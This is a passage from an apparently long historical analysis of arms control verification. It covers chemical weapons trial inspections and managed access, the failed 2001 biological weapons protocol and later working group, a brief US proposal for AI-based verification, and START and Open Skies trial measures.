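The method is good at finding a large store but would often miss a single room. A tonne of nerve agent takes up about a cubic metre, so a cheating state could keep a dangerous quantity in one zone. But it would run a one-in-five risk of being caught at each inspection, and probably a higher one, since experienced inspectors would not choose zones at random.

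Cooper thought hosts should decide in advance, for each room or missile, the minimum they needed to hide, and should start out willing to prove their innocence. Britain reported its results in a 25-page paper, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). According to Hansard (1990), the government told Parliament that other states had widely welcomed the paper. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* shows that by June 1991 Britain had also reported on two joint inspections with Germany and on trials at civil chemical plants.

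### From the trials to the treaty text

The final treaty adopts the British approach under the name of managed access. A challenged state has to let inspectors in, but it can negotiate how much they see. If it gives them less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way. The treaty lists measures the host may take, including random selective access by name. Several other rules also correspond closely to what the trials had found:

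| Finding | Rule in the treaty |
|---|---|
| Britain: a vague description of the site causes arguments about access | The accusing state must specify the site, with its coordinates |
| Britain: a depot can ship out a lot of ammunition in 48 hours | The host must begin recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country |
| West Germany: the host's opening briefing should be short | The briefing may last no more than three hours |
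| West Germany: the rights of the accusing state's observer need a definition | The host decides how far the observer may enter the site |
| Both: hosts can protect secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and switching off computers | Hosts may use all these measures |

Some of these rules might have entered the treaty without any trials, since the same officials often planned the inspections and negotiated its text. The trials more clearly led to random selective access, which the British thought of only after their first attempts had gone badly.

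The negotiators did not fully solve the problem of advance notice. A host learns of a challenge inspection at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country and can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours, five days in all. The vehicle records make it harder to remove weapons unnoticed, but they might not begin until a day after the warning. Inspectors can also look for chemical residues, which a host might not be able to clean away in time. East Germany gave the Conference a paper on how to use these residues.

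### The chemical industry

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that arms control treaties had rarely affected private companies (OTA 1993). Governments could order an air force base to admit inspectors, but most of the plants on the treaty's lists belonged to firms with competitors. If those firms had opposed the convention, they could have told legislators that foreign inspectors would steal their trade secrets.

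The large chemical companies supported the convention. They had reputations to protect, especially after reports in 1989 that a West German firm had helped Libya build a poison gas plant. Governments and industry met in Canberra that September, and in June 1991 company representatives spent three days with the negotiators in Geneva, discussing the chemical lists and the handling of industrial data and samples. By then the firms had specific trial results to discuss. In the West German trial inspection, the plant had kept its process conditions secret and the inspectors had still been able to do their work.

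### The American–Soviet agreement of 1990

On 1 June 1990, the day they signed the protocols on nuclear testing, Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement on their chemical weapons stockpiles, the two largest in the world. Both countries would stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. The Soviet Union put its stock at 40,000 tonnes, so it would have to destroy seven-eighths of its weapons. In 1989 the two governments had arranged to exchange data on their weapons and to visit each other's sites.

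The agreement seemed likely to succeed. The weapons were old and leaking, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination*, both governments had come to see them as militarily useless. In August 1990 the negotiators provisionally agreed on how to conduct two trial challenge inspections, and they expected to finish the inspection rules by the end of the year.

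They missed that date, and the agreement never took effect. The Soviet Union had no large plant for destroying chemical weapons, and the general in charge of its chemical troops estimated that building the necessary plants would cost about 3 billion roubles. After the country broke up, Russia had even less money. In 1996 the Russian prime minister told Washington that the agreement had outlived its usefulness, since the worldwide convention would cover the same weapons.

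VOA reports that the 1990 agreement led to the convention. The agreement may have helped by showing other governments that the superpowers were willing to disarm, although it never bound either of them. Russia later accepted international inspectors at its destruction plants under the convention, so inspection was probably not the main obstacle to the agreement.

### The Gulf War and the American change of position

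On 2 August 1990 the French ambassador, Pierre Morel, a leading negotiator, told the Conference that only "a political decision" could bring the talks into their final phase, and he proposed a meeting of foreign ministers. Iraq invaded Kuwait the same day. The following January, with the war under way and dozens of trials complete, the Guardian predicted in a headline that the talks would probably stay deadlocked.

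Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, so coalition soldiers went into the Gulf War in protective suits. Iraq did not use them against the coalition, which defeated it in six weeks without using chemical weapons itself. The war made the danger of chemical weapons spreading obvious to Western governments and weakened the argument that the United States needed them to deter an attack. According to conference proceedings on The Trench website (2018), the war "propelled the negotiations towards their final end".

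On 13 May 1991 Bush gave up two positions that had held back the talks. The United States had reserved the right to use chemical weapons in retaliation, and it had wanted to keep 2 percent of its stock until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. Bush promised to renounce both once the convention was in force and called for a treaty within a year. In June the Conference added the word "use" to the committee's mandate and set 1992 as the target for a final agreement.

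The United States also retreated from "anytime, anywhere" inspections. On 15 July it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a new text on challenge inspections, which gave the host more time and more ways of protecting its secrets. This moved the United States close to the British position of 1986. The war probably did not cause the change, since American military and intelligence agencies had worried about their secret sites for years. The British trials may have made it easier, because they suggested that a state could admit inspectors and still protect its secrets.

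Bush's decisions in May and the July proposal therefore dealt with different obstacles. The trials helped with inspections, but the United States could not have used them to decide whether to give up retaliation or its last 2 percent.

### Signature and the Senate

In March 1992 Australia presented a complete draft to help resolve the negotiators' remaining disagreements. The German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, followed with his own in May. Fourteen developing countries, among them China, India, Iran and Pakistan, proposed joint amendments in July, and von Wagner issued a revised text on 10 August. The Conference sent that text to the UN General Assembly in September. The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days.

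The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, so no single country could hold it up, whereas any one of 44 named states can hold up the test ban. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected the convention to take effect in early 1995, but many governments waited for the United States and Russia.

Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. After Republicans won control of the Senate the next year, Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and delayed it. The Senate scheduled a vote for September 1996, but Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, objected and support fell. The administration asked to postpone the vote to avoid defeat. Disarmament Diplomacy reported this at the time as a failure to ratify.

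Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, so the convention would enter into force 180 days later whether or not the United States had joined. If the Senate had not acted by 29 April 1997, Americans could not have served as inspectors and the United States would have had no seat on the governing council. The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with states outside it, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

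Opponents argued that the treaty would bind honest states while Iraq, Libya and North Korea stayed outside it. They also said that inspections would violate the constitutional rights of American businesses, and that two of the treaty's articles, one on sharing defensive equipment and one on trade, could help hostile states build weapons. On verification, they could cite James Woolsey. As director of the Central Intelligence Agency, he had told senators in 1994 that he did not have high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones.

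The trials partly answered the fear about business secrets, and the industry's support made that answer more convincing. The trials did nothing to resolve Woolsey's doubt. The treaty's supporters replied that American law already required the United States to destroy its stockpile, so the convention would mainly make other states do the same. They said that inspectors would make secret production riskier and more expensive even if they missed some of it.

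In the weeks before the vote, Helms and the Democratic senator Joseph Biden agreed on 28 conditions. One prohibits sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. Another requires a search warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry. The administration also agreed to merge its arms control agency into the State Department, which Helms had long wanted.

Helms proposed five more conditions that the administration could not accept. One would have delayed ratification until Russia had ratified. Another required the President to certify that American intelligence could detect, with high confidence and within a year, a violation involving one tonne of chemical agent. No trial had come close to showing that this was possible, and inspecting a random selection of rooms could not guarantee finding a tonne that fit in one room. The Senate removed all five conditions by majority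 vote.

On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 67 needed. All 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans voted for it. Dole had endorsed the treaty the day before, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, decided to support it after Clinton promised in writing to withdraw if other states abused the two disputed articles. The convention entered into force five days after the vote, with the United States as a party.

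Helms and Lott held the same Senate posts when the Senate rejected the test ban two and a half years later. In 1997, supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had an approaching deadline, the backing of a large industry and weeks to bargain over conditions. They were also asking the military to give up weapons it no longer wanted, whereas some senators in 1999 thought the country might need to test nuclear weapons again.

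### Inspections since 1997

Routine inspection under the Convention has worked on a large scale. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) counts about 1,300 inspections at declared sites in 51 states by the end of 2002. OPCW (2019) reports that inspectors had verified the destruction of 96.7 percent of about 72,300 tonnes of declared weapons by the end of 2018. Russia had finished destroying its stock in 2017. The United States had destroyed 91.5 percent of its stock by the end of 2018 and finished in July 2023, many years after the original deadline.

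No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Governments have practised them, both before and since the treaty, but they have never tested managed access in a state that another state had formally accused. The convention gives a challenged state no right to refuse an inspection, but a 1998 US law weakened that rule by allowing the President to refuse one that might threaten national security.

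Governments have seriously suspected some members of violating the convention. Syria joined in 2013 after a nerve agent attack near Damascus, and inspectors found its declaration incomplete. The organisation later concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. In 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia about the nerve agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny but did not request an inspection.

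A government that requests a challenge inspection has to name a site, which may reveal what its spies know, and then wait up to five days for inspectors to get in. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim it has been cleared. An inspection is fairly easy to start, since it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty requires a majority in favour. Even so, governments with suspicions have preferred written questions, and in Syria special investigations, to challenge inspections, which took many trials to prepare.

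## The Biological Weapons Convention and the protocol that failed in 2001

Governments banned biological weapons two decades before they agreed to ban chemical ones, but without providing for inspections. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, which helped a British effort to ban them by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. Armies valued these weapons less than chemical ones, which made it easier for governments to accept a ban they could not verify.

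A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), which the Washington think tank CSIS wrote with scientists from the drug industry, describes how badly this worked. In 1979 dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Washington suspected an accident at a military plant. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme, which according to defectors had employed over 65,000 people at more than 50 sites. Iraq, which had signed the convention in 1972, admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons too.

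The parties had introduced voluntary reporting in 1986. Each state was to send a yearly declaration of its high-security laboratories and any unusual disease outbreaks. By about 2000, only 75 states had ever sent one, although a state with nothing to report could return an empty form.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

Germs multiply, so destroying a stock of them achieves much less than destroying a stock of nerve agent. CSIS gives about 10^12 bacteria as the most that a litre of culture can hold, so a 10-litre fermenter can hold 10^13 and a millilitre 10^9. Growing from that millilitre to a full fermenter is a 10,000-fold increase, or just over 13 doublings, which takes little more than half a day at one doubling an hour. A state could therefore empty its tanks before inspectors arrived, keep a frozen vial and start again after they left.

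Comparing purchases with sales, which worked in the West German chemical plant, is less effective for biological production because a few drops of starting culture don't limit how much a facility can grow. Inspectors can instead count the nutrients the facility buys, but many of the same nutrients feed harmless strains.

The equipment does not show what a plant is for either, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon. The convention bans development but not research, and there is no clear line between the two. One of the industry scientists described a new drug plant that housed research, development and commercial production in the same building, and said it would be very hard to tell them apart. William Carpenter, who had represented American chemical companies in the talks on chemical weapons, gave a rough estimate that if the difficulty of monitoring a nuclear treaty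 is 1, a chemical treaty is somewhere from 10 to 100 and a biological one from 100 to 1,000. These numbers were only his impression, but few people had more experience with the chemical treaty.

Defence programmes also make verification difficult, because a laboratory may need a dangerous agent to test a vaccine or a mask. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American defence researchers had developed a small bomb for spreading biological agents. The government said the bomb was only for defensive research. Foreign inspectors could have confirmed that the bomb existed, but they would still have had to decide whether to believe that explanation.

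### The VEREX study

In 1991 the convention's parties asked a group of government experts to study verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, which diplomats called VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. The off-site measures included declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, while the on-site ones included interviews, audits of records, sampling and continuous monitoring.

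The experts asked the same questions about each measure:

- What relevant information could it provide, and what could it not?
- Could it separate prohibited work from legitimate work?
- Could it determine whether a state was complying?
- Was it technically feasible and affordable?
- What would it do to industry and its trade secrets?

No single measure worked well enough to be used alone, but the experts thought some combinations could help. For example, a declaration may be false, and an inspector without one has little idea what a plant is supposed to be doing. When a plant is both declared and inspected, the inspector can compare it with its owner's description.

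A special conference in 1994 accepted that some of the measures VEREX had assessed would help to strengthen the convention. It set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to negotiate a legally binding agreement that would include them. It did not conclude that the measures would catch a determined violator. VEREX had relied mainly on its members' judgement, so doubters could still question how the measures would perform at a real plant.

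### Trial visits in the 1990s

A few governments held trial inspections. Canada and the Netherlands jointly inspected a large vaccine plant, and Britain inspected a small-scale pharmaceutical plant. Both trials were reported to VEREX in 1993. In 1996, Britain and Brazil told the Ad Hoc Group about a joint practice visit, and Australia reported on a trial at a biological production plant. As in the chemical trials, visitors toured the site, read records and questioned staff, while the hosts used managed access to protect their secrets.

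Hosts generally found that they could answer the visitors' questions without revealing commercial secrets. The trials were a much weaker test of detection, because the plants were legitimate and their owners had agreed to take part. West Germany's rehearsal at the ammunition depot had the same limitation, since the inspectors had nothing to find.

Inspections of a country under real suspicion went worse. After Yeltsin's admission, Britain and the United States arranged visits with Russia to seek proof that the Soviet programme had ended. CSIS reports that these visits "ended acrimoniously" in 1994 and that ten years later Russia had still not opened a handful of military biological sites. The visits showed that a trial with a willing host can predict little about inspections of an unwilling one. They weren't a fair test of the inspection methods, though, since no method works at a site that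 inspectors can't enter.

While governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, American chemical companies hosted trial inspections that helped persuade industry and officials that inspections were tolerable. The drug industry had no comparable programme. In November 1999 Congress passed a law requiring the executive branch to hold trial inspections at companies, government installations and universities, and then to analyse the benefits and risks. According to CSIS, the Clinton and Bush administrations both ignored it. The required trials and analysis had therefore not been done when the United States decided its position on the protocol in 2001.

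### The draft protocol

The Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995 and by 1997 had a draft full of square brackets, which marked wording that at least one delegation disputed. In November 1998 the draft contained 3,200 disputed passages. In March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, replaced those that remained with his own compromises. Delegates called the result the composite text.

Under the draft protocol, states would have made detailed yearly declarations about certain laboratories and plants, including their equipment, staff and use of nutrients. Teams of four would have made two-day "transparency visits" to declared sites, with two weeks' notice. States could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

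By the start of the July session, about 50 states, nearly all of those taking part, were willing to finish the talks on the basis of Tóth's text. But Rissanen (2001) reports in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* that some delegates suspected others of endorsing the text to score "cheap points", expecting the United States to reject it anyway. Tóth still counted six areas that needed work, including definitions, declarations, investigations and the conditions for entry into force. So even without an American rejection, the negotiators could have failed to finish on time.

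### The American objections of 25 July 2001

Donald Mahley, who led the US delegation, announced the rejection on the third day of the session. Rissanen (2001) reported from Geneva in *United States Rejects Protocol* that delegates had expected the United States to turn down the composite text but were surprised that it also refused to keep negotiating any protocol of this kind.

Mahley argued that the protocol would do little to expose or deter a government that wanted biological weapons. Australia and Brazil replied that no treaty could be foolproof, and Australia added that this one would at least make cheating harder. That August, Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, three British specialists who had followed the talks closely, published a paper whose title called the rejection "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

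Supporters of the protocol thought even weak inspections would be an improvement because the existing convention had no monitoring. The Bush administration thought they could do harm, and John Bolton, its senior arms control official, later said the protocol would have given violators "a stamp of approval".

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a plant makes weapons, and that a visit would expose such a plant one time in five. If a visit finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 17 percent (0.16 ÷ 0.96). A government that reasons this way loses nothing from the visit. Bolton's objection applies if other governments treat the clean report as proof of innocence, which the accused state would certainly encourage them to do.

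Mahley also said the protocol did not sufficiently protect sensitive biodefence work. The United States did not want to show foreign visitors which attacks it could not yet stop. Cuba answered that the American defence programme was itself a concern. A country with a large secret programme has more to hide from inspectors, but other countries have more reason to want the programme inspected.

He argued that transparency visits could damage innocent companies by exposing their commercial secrets. Australia disagreed, because the draft contained measures to protect such information. The trial visits supported Australia's view, but none of those described above took place at an American company, and American companies had a great deal to lose.

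The objections about detection and secrecy conflict, because longer and more thorough visits would detect more but also expose more. Mahley said that trying to "do more" would raise the risk to legitimate American activities. At the review conference that autumn, Cuba complained that the United States had first pressed for looser rules and then rejected the protocol partly for being weak. Washington could still hold both objections, since there may be no visit that is both thorough enough to be useful and discreet enough to be acceptable. Trials could have helped to determine whether such a visit exists.

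The remaining objection concerned trade, and no trial could have helped with it. The United States belongs to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Many developing countries considered these controls discriminatory, and some wanted the protocol to end them. Washington feared that a country such as Iran would join the protocol, pass its inspections and then demand unrestricted trade in biological equipment. Mahley insisted that the convention was "a disarmament, not a trade treaty". Rissanen notes that Mahley was criticising other delegations' demands here and did not identify a flaw in the draft. Brazil replied that a treaty of this kind had to balance verification with cooperation.

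### The end of the negotiations

The other countries could have finished the protocol without the United States, as they had recently done with the Kyoto agreement on climate, but by the end of the session's second week they had decided not to. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so many delegates thought a protocol without it would be meaningless. Some also expected that China and Russia would then stay out, leaving the protocol's supporters to inspect one another. The group spent its last three weeks trying to write a report but failed, largely because some countries wanted it to blame the United States by name.

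The convention's parties met again on 19 November for their five-yearly review conference. By then, terrorists had attacked New York and Washington, and someone had posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. *Left in Limbo* (Rissanen, 2002) describes how Bolton opened by accusing Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya, Sudan and Syria of running weapons programmes. He proposed measures that mostly left the work to national governments, such as criminal laws, controls on access to dangerous germs and a code of conduct for scientists. He also wanted countries to accept international inspectors if the UN Secretary-General decided a suspicious outbreak needed investigating.

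Most delegations were willing to consider these ideas, but they also wanted to keep the Ad Hoc Group's mandate in case negotiations could resume. They were close to agreeing on a final declaration when, less than two hours before the conference was due to end on 7 December, the United States proposed terminating the mandate. The 91 states present suspended the conference for a year to keep it from collapsing.

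When the member states returned in November 2002, they agreed on a series of annual meetings about subjects such as national laws, disease surveillance and codes of conduct. They could not negotiate anything binding at these meetings, and the agenda did not include how to monitor a ban on developing or producing biological weapons.

### The industry scientists' plan

In 2004 the CSIS group of 14 experts, most of them scientists with long careers in the drug and biotechnology industries, designed the trials that the American government had not held. They doubted the claim that the convention could not be verified, because nobody had collected the data to support it. They also thought the visits in the composite text were too short to be of much use, because four people might not be able to tell in two days whether a company was cheating.

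| | Composite text, 2001 | Industry experts, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the site | Detailed | Minimal |
| Inspectors | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Advance notice | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Time on site | 2 days | About 5 days, or longer if needed |
| First tour | 2 hours, after a 3-hour briefing | At least a day |
| Samples | On request, as a last resort | One of the final product, others as a last resort |

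Their method depended on inspectors who had worked in the industry and knew what a normal plant looked like. The inspectors would compare everything they saw with what the declared product required. If a plant's operators said it made an ordinary food enzyme, for instance, they would have to explain why it needed the air filters of a high-security laboratory. Each inspector would score features such as waste treatment, growth media and staff training 0 for no concern or 1 for concern. The team would then spend its remaining time on the features scored 1.

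The inspectors would also examine the plant's collection of microbes and cross-check its records. On important points, up to three inspectors would separately ask an employee the same question, a technique borrowed from Israeli airport security. Companies could black out confidential data unrelated to weapons. The experts found that a trial would be more burdensome than an ordinary inspection by the US Food and Drug Administration only in the size of the team and possibly the length of the visit.

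They also tried to stop companies from avoiding inspection by working in small batches. A development site would qualify once it had grown a total of 10^13 cells of a listed agent, about the capacity of a 10-litre fermenter. Without the word "total", a site could have run a 9-litre fermenter repeatedly without qualifying.

From the start, trials would take place at both manufacturing plants and development sites. The experts expected manufacturing plants to be easier to judge because they repeat a fixed process. They wanted negotiations to restart quickly if trials showed that inspectors could tell a legitimate company from a disguised weapons plant. But they expected an American company's final marks to be zero. Trials at such companies could measure the cost of an inspection, the exposure of secrets and the number of false alarms, but to measure detection, the organisers would have to plant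 suspicious records or equipment without telling the inspectors.

### Whether better trials would have saved the protocol

Trials before 2001 could have helped most by easing industry's fears, as trials had done for the chemical convention. American drug companies already accepted visits from government inspectors who read their records and took samples. If a few large companies had publicly supported visits under the protocol, the Bush administration would have found it harder to reject it on industry's behalf.

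Well-designed trials could also have measured how often inspectors would detect weapons work at declared plants. This would have been useful because the Soviet Union and Iraq both hid such work behind legitimate commercial activity. But a trial at a known plant can't show whether a government has undeclared ones, so even a very good result would not have resolved Mahley's doubts about hostile states.

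The defence programme is a harder case, because a trial could not have settled which kinds of defensive research the convention permits. A trial at an American military laboratory might have shown that visitors could check the programme without learning its secrets, as the British had tried to show at their nuclear sites, but the small bomb would have been just as hard to explain after a successful trial.

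The way the United States rejected the protocol suggests that better trials would not have changed its position, because officials had no result in mind that would persuade them. In 1987, Reagan and 34 senators had named the on-site measurement that would satisfy them on nuclear testing, and a joint experiment could show that it was practical. In 2001, Mahley said his government had looked for changes that would make the protocol acceptable and had found none. Five months later, it tried to abolish the negotiating group.

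The failure to hold the trials that Congress had ordered supports the same conclusion. The industry experts thought the science and the inspection methods were good enough, but that American officials and companies lacked the will to press ahead. They could not have known the methods were good enough before testing them, but they were probably right about the lack of will, at least in 2001. The trials might have mattered more if the Clinton administration had held them in the mid-1990s, early in the talks, when the industry's position was less settled.

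### The working group since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when a review conference created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific advances, and help for poorer countries. It decides by consensus and must report to the next review conference in 2027.

The group has not been negotiating a new protocol. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the group's draft report of December 2025 would set up another working group, open to all parties, to develop verification measures that might or might not be legally binding. The parties failed to finish the report that month. Russia then blocked the agenda of their annual meeting, which ended after a day. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes the progress at a further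 session in February 2026 as modest.

At the next session, in August 2026, delegates marked agreed passages in green and informally agreed ones in yellow. By the end of the week, the two colours covered 93.5 percent of the report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This percentage overstates how secure the text is, because every green passage is provisional until delegates accept the whole document. On the first day, several delegates also refused to confirm wording that they had already accepted in informal talks.

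The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and India wanted any arrangement to treat all states equally. By the last day, delegates had agreed on almost all of the list of subjects that future verification talks might cover. They have yet to settle other disputes, including some over export controls and economic sanctions, which also divided them in 2001.

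The Iranian and Russian delegations had raised objections in recent sessions, while the great majority supported the report's general direction. Yet Russia says it wants to go further than the report. On 23 September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. Russia risks little by supporting a future protocol as long as other countries can't agree to negotiate one.

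The working group has one week of meetings left, which the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* lists as 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could implode if the delegates fail to agree. If they do agree, the parties could start discussing verification measures in earnest, as they first did in VEREX in 1992.

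### The American proposal for an AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had resisted talks on verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and NTI, an American foundation that works on nuclear and biological threats and had paid for the CSIS study, welcomed it.

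Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute UN speech on the subject, and his government published no paper to explain it. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) argued that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opportunity and worry less about the technical details, but warned that the opportunity was fading because nothing further had happened by early December.

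The administration held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said that AI could help countries fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said only that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". According to The Trench, whose author attended, the speakers avoided a question about how anyone would establish that such a system worked.

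Software could search trade records and scientific papers faster than the analysts VEREX had in mind, and it might suggest which sites to visit. But the records of a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike to a computer for the same reasons they look alike to a person. Its designers would also have very few confirmed weapons programmes to test it on, and the best-known ones, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, are more than thirty years old.

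The proposal seems to have gone no further. When the working group met in August 2026, the only working paper it had received came from Iran and dealt with attacks on medical and biological facilities. CBW Events' daily reports on that session record American objections about funding, the choice of experts and the word "legally-binding", but no American plan for an AI verification system.

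## Trials for START, Open Skies and nuclear warhead dismantlement

American and Soviet negotiators had been working since 1982 on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear forces, when they decided to try out some of its inspections early. On 23 September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures* (1989). According to its full title, the measures would apply "pending the conclusion" of START. Earlier that year, President Bush had proposed that each side practise counting the warheads on the other's missiles and demonstrate tags for marking the missiles.

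Before the START trials, the US and Soviet governments already knew roughly what the treaty would limit. *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* (Thomson, 1992) traces the main numbers to the summits of 1986 and 1987. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The trials could therefore focus on how to check those numbers.

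### Counting warheads under covers

A satellite can count missile silos and submarines, but it can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) notes that START would count the Soviet SS-N-23 submarine missile as carrying four warheads, although the Soviets had apparently tested it with as many as ten. A submarine with 16 of these missiles could carry 160 warheads but be counted as carrying 64.

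Inspectors could settle the matter by looking, but neither side wanted the other to see the shape of its warheads or the platform that held them. The treaty's solution was a form of managed access. An official analysis that the Federation of American Scientists has put online sets out the procedure, which for a missile in a silo goes roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors choose a missile and use a satellite receiver to confirm that their escorts have brought them to the right silo.
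2. They watch the silo from within 50 metres while the crew opens it, and check that no vehicle or container nearby takes warheads away.
3. The crew puts hard or soft covers over the warheads. The inspectors have examined the covers beforehand, and the covers must not make the warheads harder to count.
4. The inspectors look at the front of the missile for up to 15 minutes and count the covered objects.

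If inspectors counted more objects than the treaty allowed for that type of missile, the host had to show that the extra ones were not warheads. Showing that an object gave off no radiation wasn't enough, because the treaty's definition of a re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, didn't require it to contain a nuclear weapon. Inspectors therefore only had to count objects, which was much easier to do without exposing secrets than finding out whether a warhead was real.

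Each side could make up to ten of these inspections a year. Suppose a government secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and each inspection covered one missile chosen at random. Ten inspections would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty would have about an 88 percent chance. Inspectors might miss a few extra warheads for years, but a government could not safely overload a large part of its force.

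Tags were less successful. Each legal missile would carry a mark that nobody could copy or move, so a missile without one would be an obvious violation. In December 1990, more than a year after the Jackson Hole agreement, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that experts had not fully resolved whether a cheater could counterfeit or transfer the tags, or whether they would be practical. The treaty adopted a much simpler "unique identifier" for mobile missiles, a production number that the owner applied. Inspectors could compare the numbers with the owner's declarations, but the numbers were less protected against forgery than the advocates of tagging had wanted.

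The United States also stopped seeking the right to inspect any site it chose. The Office of Technology Assessment judged unlimited inspections impractical, partly because preparing many hundreds of American sites for Soviet inspectors could cost tens of billions of dollars. The final treaty named three "suspect" sites on each side that the other could inspect. It also let inspectors permanently monitor the gates of missile factories at Votkinsk and Pavlograd in the Soviet Union and at Promontory in Utah.

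### Rehearsals for START and its entry into force

It is difficult to say how much of this came from the trial measures, because the negotiators also had experience from inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Those inspections had begun in 1988, and American monitors were already stationed at Votkinsk. The Office of Technology Assessment looked to that treaty for lessons when it studied START. But the earlier treaty had eliminated its missiles, so counting warheads on missiles that would remain in service was new, and the two sides had most to gain from practising it.

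Rehearsals continued after the START negotiations ended. A history of the American inspection agency, available from the Federation of American Scientists, describes mock inspections at every American missile, bomber and submarine site that the treaty covered. The visiting teams found problems and suggested better ways of escorting inspectors. An agreement signed with the treaty also provided for each side to exhibit its missiles and bombers before the treaty came into force. The heads of the American and Soviet inspection agencies joined the teams that measured the weapons. The measurements gave later inspectors a reference for recognising each type of missile.

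Bush and Gorbachev signed START in Moscow on 31 July 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up five months later, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had weapons covered by the treaty on their territory. Those four countries and the United States signed a protocol in Lisbon on 23 May 1992 that made all five parties to the treaty. The US Senate approved the treaty that October by 93 to 6, but Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the other three had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine joined last, after long bargaining over its security, and START entered into force on 5 December 1994. The trials had no bearing on that delay because no country was delaying the treaty over how to count warheads.

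### A flight over Hungary without cameras

In May 1989, while the START talks continued, Bush revived an old American proposal to let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Canada offered to host a conference of NATO and Warsaw Pact members on the idea. Canada and Hungary decided to try a flight first.

On 6 January 1990 a Canadian C-130 transport plane took off from Budapest and flew a large figure of eight over Hungary for three hours, at heights between 1,500 and 4,900 metres. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Open Skies' Inspection Takes Off*, the plane carried no cameras or special radar, and a Canadian diplomat said the crew saw what they could from the windows. The participants judged the test a complete success because it showed that two countries from opposing alliances could arrange such a flight quickly and safely.

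The test flight answered a question about air traffic control and left aside the issues that would divide the negotiators when they met in Ottawa five weeks later:

| Issue | Dispute in 1990 | Rule in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The United States wanted to use its own planes, while the Soviet Union feared hidden equipment | The observing state may bring its own plane, but the host can insist on supplying one |
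| Sensors | The United States wanted a wide range of sensors, while the Soviet Union wanted to restrict them | Cameras, infrared scanners and radar, all with limits on how much detail they may record |
| Routes | The Soviet Union wanted to close some areas for reasons of national security | The whole territory is open, with restrictions only for flight safety |

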